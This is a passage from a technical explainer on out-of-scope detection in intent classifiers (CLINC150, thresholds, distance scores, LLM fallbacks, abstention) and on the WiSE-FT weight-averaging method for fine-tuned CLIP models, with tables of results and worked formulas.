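| Delivery | 4.0 | 92.6% | −6.0 | 92.6% | 8.0 | 99.7% |
| Account access | 0.5 | 2.8% | −9.5 | 2.8% | 1.0 | 0.1% |

Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A result of 92.6% therefore means that "delivery" fits the query much better than the other two labels do, though it may still fit badly.

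Some unfamiliar inputs scale up a classifier's scores, making it almost certain of its answer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit that blocks negative signals and passes positive ones on unchanged, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the softmax score of one label approaches 1. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes this mainly to using a single set of weights, which ignores uncertainty about what the weights should be.

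But nobody can multiply a customer's message by 1,000, and *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that such examples give a misleading picture of deep networks. A deep network filters its input for features that matter to its task, so an input without those features may well get a low confidence score. If that is right, the shop should worry less about gibberish than about messages that contain something familiar, like the one from Leeds.

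### The CLINC150 test

Most early datasets for intent classification had no out-of-scope queries. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150 to fill this gap. It has 100 training queries for each of 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and travel, plus 1,200 out-of-scope queries such as "how are my sports teams doing". Crowdworkers wrote all the queries. Only about 69% of those written in response to prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries were out of scope, and someone had to check each one against the 150 intents.

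Larson and colleagues tried three ways of rejecting queries. One adds a 151st label, "out of scope", and trains the model on examples of such queries. Another rejects any query whose highest softmax score falls below a threshold. The third puts a separate yes-or-no classifier in front of the main one. The table shows the results for BERT, their most accurate model on valid queries. Recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system rejected.

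| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra label, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate classifier first | 94.4% | 46.5% |

The problem isn't solved, although a company that looked only at the first column would think it was. The extra label works better with more examples, but examples are expensive to collect, and a few hundred can't cover everything a customer might ask.

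### Specialists and generalists on the same queries

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* repeated the test in 2026 with two models, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on data that included 250 examples of the extra label, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used zero-shot. The last column below is calculated from the paper's F1 scores.

| Model | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Valid queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
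| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | about 11 of 4,500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | about 160 of 4,500 |

Claude Haiku missed 144 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries, while RoBERTa missed 419. But Haiku was less accurate on valid queries, partly because it rejected more of them. At these rates, RoBERTa makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 20% of queries are out of scope, and Haiku makes fewer if the share is higher.

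Older general-purpose models did much worse. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT half of CLINC150's intents as its labels and treated queries about the other half as out of scope. ChatGPT rejected 37.3% of the out-of-scope queries, while two fine-tuned models designed to detect such queries rejected 80.0% and 91.6%. When the prompt listed all 150 intents, ChatGPT answered with a label that wasn't on the list in about 8.5% of cases.

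Both models caught fewer out-of-scope queries when the list of intents was longer, but ChatGPT's performance fell much further. With 5 intents and five solved examples of each, ChatGPT caught 88.9% of out-of-scope queries and a fine-tuned model caught 90.9%. With 40 intents, ChatGPT caught 32.8% and the fine-tuned model 77.3%. With the longer list, giving ChatGPT five examples per intent instead of one raised its accuracy on valid queries but made it catch fewer out-of-scope queries.

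*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) compared seven language models with SetFit, a fine-tuned sentence encoder, on messages from real users. The language models' prompts included solved examples. Their out-of-scope recall, averaged over six datasets, ranged from 24.6% for Claude Instant to 64.1% for Mistral Large. SetFit reached 37.8%, or 48.9% after the researchers added damaged copies of its training messages as out-of-scope examples, such as "looking for a XYCVD QSDER" in place of "looking for a gaming laptop". On one dataset, from a gaming company, SetFit without the damaged copies caught 79.8% of out-of-scope messages, more than any of the language models.

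*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes earlier findings on language models and fine-tuned intent classifiers as contradictory. Much of the contradiction probably arises because the studies used different general-purpose models, numbers of labels and rules for rejecting out-of-scope queries.

### What a threshold costs

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, show how much the rejection rule matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150's valid queries alone and compared two scores for deciding what to reject. One was the softmax score. The other measures how far a query lies from the training data in the network's feature space:

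d(x) = min over c of (ψ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ψ(x) − μ_c)

Here ψ(x) is the list of features the network computes for query x, and μ_c is the average of those lists over training queries with label c. The matrix Σ describes how much features normally vary around these averages, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where valid queries also vary a lot. This distance can be large for every label at once, whereas softmax probabilities must sum to 1 across the labels.

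The table applies their error rates to 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are out of scope.

| Score | Threshold set to | Valid messages rejected (of 9,000) | Out-of-scope messages missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | catch 95% of out-of-scope messages | 1,044 | 50 |
| Softmax | keep 95% of valid messages | 450 | 125 |
| Distance | catch 95% of out-of-scope messages | 612 | 50 |
| Distance | keep 95% of valid messages | 450 | 73 |

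With softmax, the stricter threshold catches 75 more out-of-scope messages but also rejects 594 more valid ones, about eight for each extra out-of-scope message it catches. More than half of the messages it rejects are valid. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Larson and colleagues consider a wrong rejection less harmful because the customer can try again, whereas a missed out-of-scope message gets a completely wrong response.

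Claude Haiku caught 85.6% of out-of-scope queries while rejecting about 3.5% of valid ones. A fine-tuned RoBERTa that rejects 5% of valid queries catches 87.5% of out-of-scope ones with a softmax threshold and 92.7% with the distance score. The 58.1% recall in the 2026 comparison therefore reflects the rejection rule more than fine-tuning. RoBERTa's figures are slightly too high because this measure sets the threshold on the test queries, and a shop would have to set it on other data.

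Fine-tuning actually helps the distance method. Podolskiy and colleagues found that it gathers the queries for each intent into a tight cluster, well apart from the others, which leaves unfamiliar queries outside. But a distance rule can also work without it. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, used a small general-purpose encoder with 22 million weights and left it unchanged. They split each intent's training queries into two clusters and drew a boundary around each, at a radius of

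r = μ + λσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's queries to its centre. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 1, λ = 1 puts the boundary at 5 and λ = 0.5 puts it at 4.5, which rejects more. The system rejects a query that lies outside every boundary.

Xu and colleagues report that their method achieved higher out-of-scope F1 scores than seven earlier methods. All the methods scored lower as the number of supported intents grew, and the researchers attribute this to more overlap in meaning between valid and out-of-scope queries. Part of the decline may come from how F1 is calculated, since supporting more of a dataset's intents leaves fewer out-of-scope queries in the test, and F1 tends to fall when the target class is rarer.

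### Queries that almost fit

CLINC150 makes out-of-scope queries look easier to detect than they often are. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of its out-of-scope queries and found that only 4 were about banking. A bank's customers are more likely to ask for a banking service that the software doesn't support.

The researchers tested such near misses using BANKING77, a dataset with 77 banking intents. They removed 27 intents from the label list and used queries for those intents as the near misses. A RoBERTa model trained on ten examples per remaining intent detected 94.0% of unrelated queries and 79.1% of near misses. The threshold chosen for near misses also rejected more valid queries, and in-scope accuracy was 59.7% instead of 70.3%.

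More training data didn't solve the problem. In a similar test on CLINC150's banking queries, RoBERTa was more confident on near misses after training on the full dataset than after five examples per intent. Shared keywords didn't fully explain the errors either. Zhang and colleagues took a query about improving a credit score and masked the words it shared with valid queries, which left little more than "i'd … to make my … … better". RoBERTa labelled the masked query a request to change a credit limit, with a confidence of 0.86.

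Some apparent failures are mistakes in the dataset. Podolskiy and colleagues found that CLINC150 labels "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope, although weather is one of its intents. Others are real errors on queries that resemble a supported task. For example, their model accepted "read my friend's text message" as a request to send one.

### When the valid data changes too

A rule for rejecting out-of-scope inputs can fail because the valid inputs have changed. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested this on classifiers of scanned pages. RVL-CDIP contains 16 kinds of document, such as letters and invoices, from lawsuits against tobacco companies. They measured how well each model's confidence separated 2,915 out-of-scope pages from valid pages, first with valid pages from the original test set and then with newer ones from other sources. A score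 of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Model | Valid pages from RVL-CDIP | Valid pages from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on images | 0.874 | 0.624 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on text | 0.859 | 0.841 |
| LayoutLMv3, fine-tuned on both | 0.893 | 0.827 |
| SigLIP 2, zero-shot on images | 0.673 | 0.916 |

ResNet-50 seemed good at spotting out-of-scope pages, but Larson and Leach conclude that image models like it had mostly learned what old tobacco-company scans look like. When the valid pages also looked different from those scans, its confidence did little to distinguish them from out-of-scope pages. BERT, which reads only the text, did almost as well as before. SigLIP 2, the generalist, did best on the newer pages but badly on the original ones. It classified only 54% of the original pages correctly, so it had low confidence in many valid ones.

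The generalist led on newer pages partly because about a tenth of the specialists' training labels were wrong. After retraining on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 scored 0.924 on those pages, slightly above SigLIP 2.

None of the 13 specialists with the original labels reliably rejected out-of-scope pages. At a threshold that kept 95% of the newer valid pages, the best one still accepted 59.5% of out-of-scope pages. BERT's average confidence on out-of-scope pages was 92.9%. Similarly, detectors of machine-written text misclassified human writing on unfamiliar topics with near-certainty.

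### Handing doubtful queries to a generalist

The shop could pass a doubtful query to a larger general-purpose model instead of rejecting it. This limits the added delay, since the specialist still answers most queries itself. In the 2026 CLINC150 study, RoBERTa typically took 2.4 milliseconds per query and Claude Haiku took 981.

The weak point is deciding which messages are doubtful. Arora and colleagues ran SetFit up to 20 times on each message with random parts of the network switched off, and used disagreement between the runs to decide when to call Claude 3 Haiku. On five datasets whose training and test messages came from the same source, SetFit alone had an average F1 of 69.8 and Haiku 76.0. The combination scored 74.0, closing about two-thirds of the gap, and took a little over half of Haiku's time.

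Handing queries to Haiku helped least on the sixth dataset, where it was most needed. SetFit was trained on a shopping assistant's messages and tested on questions from a forum. It scored 45.9, Haiku 61.9 and the combination 48.5, which closes only a sixth of the gap. Presumably SetFit's runs often agreed on the same wrong label, so those queries never reached Haiku.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, found a similar limit with newer models that scored students' mathematics conversations. Small models from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 generations output a confidence level with each score, and a larger model took over when confidence was low. Two of the three pairs were not detectably less accurate than the large model alone. In the third, the small model gave nearly the same confidence every time, and no threshold could close the accuracy gap.

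The fallback model also has to be good. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, 41 open models with at most 9 billion weights averaged only 46.8% accuracy on CLINC150's intents. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, used Llama 3.1-8B as the fallback for a small fine-tuned classifier and tested the pair on real messages to a deployed system. Without fine-tuning Llama, F1 was 83.1 when Llama received a small share of the messages and 74.8 when it received all of them.

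Fine-tuning Llama reduced this problem. Zaera and colleagues turned each training message into two examples, one with the correct label among the options and one in which all three options were wrong and the answer was "out of scope", so they needed no real out-of-scope messages. When Llama handled every message, fine-tuning raised its out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and its accuracy on valid messages from 76.8% to 85.6%. On three public datasets, though, accuracy on valid messages fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points. The best fallback in this experiment was therefore a second specialist trained to decline out-of-scope messages.

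### Specialists that write their answers

A generative specialist can produce any text, so it could answer "none of these" even if that wasn't one of its training labels, but training only on permitted labels makes this unlikely. Adding an instruction to decline such queries may not help much, because fine-tuning can erode skills that the training doesn't use. Sun and Dredze's fine-tuned models handled a reworded instruction for the same task, but declining requires a different kind of output.

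Even training a model with a label for missing information may not be enough. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B learned to use "not enough information" mainly when the evidence field was empty. The training examples have to include the kind of missing information the model will encounter in use.

Training that rewards answers can also make a model worse at declining to answer when it should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested language models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning for reasoning made the models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain when they should. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) puts the average decline in abstention at 24% and reports that it occurred even in fields the reasoning training had covered. This training is much broader than the shop's, so these results are only indirect evidence about narrow specialists.

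Generalists have the same weakness. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a model may recognise in its reasoning that information is missing and still answer. Reinforcement learning improved both recognition and abstention, but a clear gap between them remained.

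### Declining too often

A model that declined every query would catch all the out-of-scope ones but answer none of the others. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) therefore checks both whether a model trained to abstain declines questions it used to get wrong and whether it still answers those it used to get right. General-purpose models can abstain too often even without such training, as GPT-5 did when it overused "not enough information" on medical claims.

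A model's overall accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at valid queries if the test contains many out-of-scope ones. Arora and colleagues added a check to Mistral-7B that compared each query's internal features with those of the training examples for the chosen label. On the gaming company's messages, the share of out-of-scope messages detected rose from 20.5% to 95.0%, but accuracy on valid messages fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. Overall accuracy still more than doubled, from 35.7% to 78.0%, because about 68% of the test messages were out of scope. If only a tenth had been out of scope, overall accuracy would have fallen from about 64% to 46% at the same detection and accuracy rates.

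## How does WiSE-FT recover robustness by averaging weights?

WiSE-FT averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. With CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image model, the averaged model was slightly more accurate than the fine-tuned one on reference data and more accurate than either of the two models on shifted data. Researchers only partly understand why this works. Later studies found tasks where it didn't help, mostly ones that the base model performed poorly on.

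### A classifier made from captions

CLIP has an image encoder that turns pictures into lists of numbers and a text encoder that turns captions into lists of the same length. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures from the web to make each picture's list match the list for its own caption better than the lists for other captions.

To use CLIP zero-shot, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon". If g(x) is the list for picture x and wⱼ is the list for the caption of class j, the score for that class is

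sⱼ(x) = g(x) · wⱼ

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. CLIP picks the class with the highest score.

The caption lists form a matrix that works like the output layer of an ordinary classifier. Wortsman and colleagues, who introduced WiSE-FT in 2021, started fine-tuning from this layer, so every weight in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in a base model that can already do the task. Starting from this layer also avoids using a randomly initialized one, which, according to Kumar and colleagues, distorts good features.

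### The two steps

1. Fine-tune the base model as usual, which changes its weights from θ₀ to θ₁.
2. Average each weight with its counterpart: θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The mixing coefficient α is the share of the fine-tuned weights. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.60 after fine-tuning. With α = 0.5 it becomes 0.40, and with α = 0.25 it becomes 0.30. In code, the method takes only a few lines:

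```
base  = load_zero_shot_model()
tuned = fine_tune(copy(base), task_data)
for name in base.weights:
    mixed[name] = (1 - alpha) * base[name] + alpha * tuned[name]
```

The result is a single model of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model. Trying another α requires no new training.

With LoRA, the specialist's weights are W₀ + BA, so averaging them with the base weights W₀, with weight α on the specialist, gives W₀ + αBA. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) notes that scaling the LoRA update by α therefore gives exactly the weighted average.

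### Results with CLIP

For their main experiments, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336px on ImageNet and tested it on five natural shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and the like | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
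| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied scenes | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A, photos that an older model got wrong | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points but lowered average accuracy on shifted data by 4.8 points. It did improve accuracy on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles the training data.

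Tossing a coin for each image to choose between the two original models would, on average, give the midpoint of their accuracies, which makes it a natural baseline for the averaged model. The midpoint is 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts, and WiSE-FT scored 5.4 and 5.9 points higher. It also beat the better of the two originals on every test set in the table. However, its accuracy still fell by 9.9 points from ImageNet to the average of the shifts, compared with 3.2 for zero-shot CLIP.

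The gain on ImageNet is surprising because fine-tuning is designed specifically to raise accuracy on that kind of data. Across seven image datasets, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 was 0.6 to 2.8 points more accurate on the reference data than ordinary fine-tuning.

Wortsman and colleagues tested six more shifts. The wildlife row shows F1 scores, and the other rows show accuracy. For the two video tests, they fine-tuned only the output layer.

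| Shifted test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, small pictures | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2, small pictures | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in other places | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

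The averaged model was more accurate than the fine-tuned one on all six tests. On the two video tests, however, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than either, so a user who cared only about those videos would have done better without fine-tuning.

Averaging weights also helped other models of the time, though less clearly. For ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, averaging at α = 0.5 raised mean accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts from 75.0% after fine-tuning to 78.4%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points. For BASIC-L, a stronger model, it raised the mean from 76.3% to 83.4%, still below the zero-shot model's 84.1%.

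### A problem that reference data can hide

WiSE-FT also makes a model less sensitive to its training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, at two learning rates, one ten times the other. After ten passes through the data, the two models differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted data.

Someone with only ImageNet data would have had no good reason to prefer the more robust model. Tuning the settings on ImageNet could even make the model less robust. Increasing the learning rate from a very small value to a moderate one raised accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 8 on the shifted datasets.

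WiSE-FT recovered most of the robustness lost at the higher learning rate. Varying α gave combinations of reference and shifted accuracy at least as good as those from any other learning rate, training length or similar setting the researchers tried.

### When only the output layer changes

The method is easiest to understand when fine-tuning leaves the image encoder alone and changes the output layer from W₀ to W₁. The averaged model's scores are then

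g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is the weighted average of the two models' outputs, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. With α = 0.5, this version scored 83.7% on ImageNet and 75.9% on the five shifts. The fine-tuned output layer alone scored 85.2% and 72.6%.

Averaging outputs can help if the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is right. The scores below are invented to show how this works:

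| Picture | Class | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a lemon | Lemon | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Photo of a lemon | Tennis ball | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Sketch of a lemon | Lemon | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Sketch of a lemon | Tennis ball | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Each model gets one picture wrong by a small margin, and the average gets both right.

Wortsman and colleagues found signs of this in CLIP. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two output layers trained on different halves of ImageNet. The gap between the top two scores was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model on shifted data. When the two models disagreed, the averaged model's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned model's on every ImageNet shift except ImageNet-V2.

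Zhu, Cui and Zhang give a mathematical reason for the benefit in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024). Suppose the two models' errors average out to zero, are independent, and have variances V₀ and V₁. The variance of the combined error is

(1 − α)²V₀ + α²V₁

and it is smallest when α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁). If the variances are equal, an even mix halves the error variance. If V₀ is 3 and V₁ is 1, the best α is 0.75 and the combined variance is 0.75, so adding a much noisier model still improves on the better one.

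Two models that share their pre-training are unlikely to make fully independent errors. A formula from earlier work, which Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, apply to a related method, takes this into account. When two models are averaged, the expected error on shifted data is roughly

bias² + ½ variance + ½ covariance + a term for the distance between their weights

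If the models always make the same errors, the covariance equals the variance and averaging does not help. The last term grows as the models' weights move apart. The formula assumes both models were trained in the same way, so it fits an average of two fine-tuned models better than WiSE-FT.

### Why a whole network can be averaged

When fine-tuning changes every layer, averaging the weights is no longer the same as averaging the outputs, and averaging the weights of unrelated networks fails badly. For example, in a network that computes a × b × x, where a and b are the weights, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the output x, but their average, (0, 0), always gives 0. Similarly, averaging the weights of two full-sized networks trained from different random starting points typically produces a network that does no better than an untrained one.

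Fine-tuning usually keeps a network close to its starting point. If fine-tuning moves the weights only from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.9), the output changes from x to 1.08x. The averaged weights, (1.1, 0.95), give 1.045x, which is almost exactly the midpoint of 1.04x.

Researchers call two networks linearly mode-connected if accuracy stays high all the way along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed a slightly more general property. On ImageNet and all five shifts, and for every α they tried,

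Acc(θ) ≥ (1 − α)Acc(θ₀) + αAcc(θ₁)

where θ is the averaged model. This describes the result without explaining it, and they left the shape of the error along the line as an open problem.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) discusses a stronger property, in which the features at each layer of the averaged network are proportional to the average of the two networks' features. Where this holds, averaging weights should behave much like averaging outputs, but the two can differ in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that averaging CLIP's weights preserved the structure of its original features, while averaging the models' features directly left a structure dominated by the fine-tuned model.

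Averaging weights can fail even when two networks share a starting point. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that accuracy collapsed along the straight line between a pre-trained and a fine-tuned model if the learning rate was large or if a misleading cue predicted the training labels perfectly. SciFact's empty evidence fields, which revealed the "not enough information" label, are that kind of cue. WiSE-FT might therefore do little for a model that has learned such a shortcut, though nobody seems to have tested this on SciFact.

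Language models add another complication. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that copies of one text model, fine-tuned on the same task, could end up in a few separate regions of good weights, and that copies in the same region tended to generalise in the same way. More pre-training seems to help, as *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) found that versions of RoBERTa with more pre-training were easier to connect after fine-tuning. Both papers connected fine-tuned models with one another, whereas WiSE-FT connects a fine-tuned model with its base.

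### Diluting misleading cues

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) found that WiSE-FT correctly classified many shifted pictures that both zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP got wrong, so choosing the more confident model can't explain every correction. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the share of such pictures was larger than WiSE-FT's accuracy gain over the better of the two models.

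Their explanation is that the models rely on different misleading cues. Imagine a dog with brown fur standing on grass. In the training pictures, cows stood on grass and camels had brown fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and fur:

| Class | Model using background | Model using fur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
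| Camel | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The zero-shot and fine-tuned models both misclassify an image of a dog, but they give different wrong answers. Averaging preserves their shared evidence for "dog" and halves the evidence for each wrong answer.

Lin and colleagues extended this to a model with many cues. In one example with three classes, each network uses two reliable cues and three unreliable ones, and the networks share no cues. Suppose that after a shift, each unreliable cue points to the right class 40% of the time and to each wrong class 30% of the time. In a single network, a particular wrong class outscores the right one only if all three unreliable cues point to it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. In the combined network, at least five of the six unreliable cues must point to it and none to the right class, which has a probability of 7 × 0.3⁶, or about 0.5%.

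In this theory, a model can become more robust by using a larger number of misleading cues, as well as by removing them, which is the usual advice. Using more of them helps because each then has less influence.

An experiment with artificial images supports the idea. Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to pictures of handwritten digits, and the colours predicted the digit in training but less reliably in the test. In the mildest test, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and the average of their outputs scored 78.6%. With only one misleading colour, both networks learned the same cue and averaging gained little. Because the experiment averaged outputs, it tests the part of the theory about different cues but not the averaging of weights.

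The theory also suggests that averaging weights should do better than averaging outputs when the cues both models use are mostly reliable. In the theory's simplified network, a shared cue counts four times as much as it does in one model when the weights are averaged, but only twice as much when the outputs are. Cues that only one model uses count the same either way.

In practice, neither averaging weights nor averaging outputs is consistently more accurate. With a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32, Zhu and colleagues measured 50.5% accuracy on the ImageNet shifts for averaged weights and 50.0% for averaged outputs. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 51.0% for averaged weights and 51.8% for averaged outputs with the same size of model. The clearer advantage of averaging weights is that it requires running only one model instead of two.

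### Too much confidence after fine-tuning

If one model's scores are much larger than the other's, that model dominates the average. Lin and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 was overconfident on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, it gave its chosen class an average probability of more than 70% but was right only 37% of the time.

This seems to conflict with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that the zero-shot model was more confident than the fine-tuned model under shift. But they measured gaps between raw scores in a larger CLIP model with only its output layer fine-tuned. Their finding may not hold when the whole network is fine-tuned.

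Lin and colleagues reduced the overconfidence with two common training methods. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target from 100% to, say, 80% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. With both, the averaged model's accuracy on the five shifts rose from 63.0% to 64.9%, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed about the same (81.7% and 81.6%).

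Part of that gain could have come from a better fine-tuned model, since its own accuracy under shift rose from 53.8% to 56.6%. To check, the researchers divided the original fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging, which reduces its influence. This nearly matched the result of the new training, so overconfidence was probably a large part of the problem.

### Choosing α

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. Their results for two CLIP models show how much the choice of α matters. Shifted accuracy is the mean accuracy across the five ImageNet shifts.

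| α | ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet | ViT-L/14@336px, shifted | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 63.4 |
| 0.50 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 | 82.6 | 61.4 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| 1.00 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

Accuracy peaks at a higher α on reference data than on shifted data. Choosing α for ViT-B/16 by ImageNet accuracy would give a value between 0.65 and 0.75. Compared with the default, that would gain 0.9 points on ImageNet and lose 1.6 to 3.2 points on the shifted data. The default is the safer choice here when there are no shifted examples to test on.

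Oh and colleagues measured how much accuracy WiSE-FT loses when α is chosen without knowing the shift. When they chose α for CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet validation data, the averaged model scored 51.0% on the shifted test sets. Choosing the best α for each shifted test set, using its correct labels, raised this to 55.0%. That is the most WiSE-FT could score here, and a user couldn't expect to reach it without those labels.

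Some papers report figures closer to the ceiling. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), a study of a fashion product search model, tried ten values of α and kept the one that did best on its evaluation benchmarks. It argues that choosing a single number carries little risk of overfitting. That is reasonable, but a user with no labelled data from the new source can't choose α this way.

A small labelled sample would show only large differences in accuracy between values of α. If the shop labelled 50 phone transcripts and a model got 75% of them right, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way. A sample that size might rule out a terrible α, but it couldn't show whether 0.4 or 0.6 was better.

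The best α also depends on the amount of training data. With one example per class, Wortsman and colleagues got the best results from a small α, because the fine-tuned output layer was worse than the zero-shot one. With more examples, larger values worked better.

### One α for every input and every weight

No single α suits every picture, so Zhu and colleagues set the fine-tuned model's share separately for each one. They collect the training pictures that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong. The closer a new picture lies to this group in the fine-tuned model's features, the more weight they give the fine-tuned model's output. For CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised mean accuracy on the shifts from 60.6% with WiSE-FT to 61.8%, with almost no change on ImageNet.

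DaWin, the method proposed by Oh and colleagues, uses each model's uncertainty. It measures the entropy H of the predicted probabilities, which is zero when a model is certain and high when it spreads its prediction over many classes. The share of the fine-tuned weights for input x is

α(x) = exp(−H₁(x)) / [exp(−H₀(x)) + exp(−H₁(x))]

where H₀ is the base model's entropy and H₁ the fine-tuned model's. If H₀ is 1.5 and H₁ is 0.5, α is about 0.73. On CLIP ViT-B/32, DaWin reached 54.4% on the shifts, 3.3 points more than WiSE-FT, and lost 0.4 points on ImageNet.

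Both methods run the two original models on every input, so they lose WiSE-FT's main practical advantage. DaWin also adjusts its shares using the whole set of unlabelled test inputs, which a shop answering messages one at a time wouldn't have.

A single α may also be too crude for the weights themselves. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a study of models that predict the properties of molecules, compares WiSE-FT with training that penalises distance from the original weights. When the training loss is close to quadratic, the penalty also produces a weighted average of the old and new weights, but the share of the new weights in each direction is

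λ / (λ + δ)

where λ is how sharply the loss curves in that direction and δ is the strength of the penalty. With δ = 1, a direction with λ = 9 keeps 90% of the fine-tuned change, and one with λ = 0.25 keeps only 20%. The penalty thus preserves the changes that matter most to the new task. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, though, it never did better than WiSE-FT with the best α.

### When the base model can't do the task

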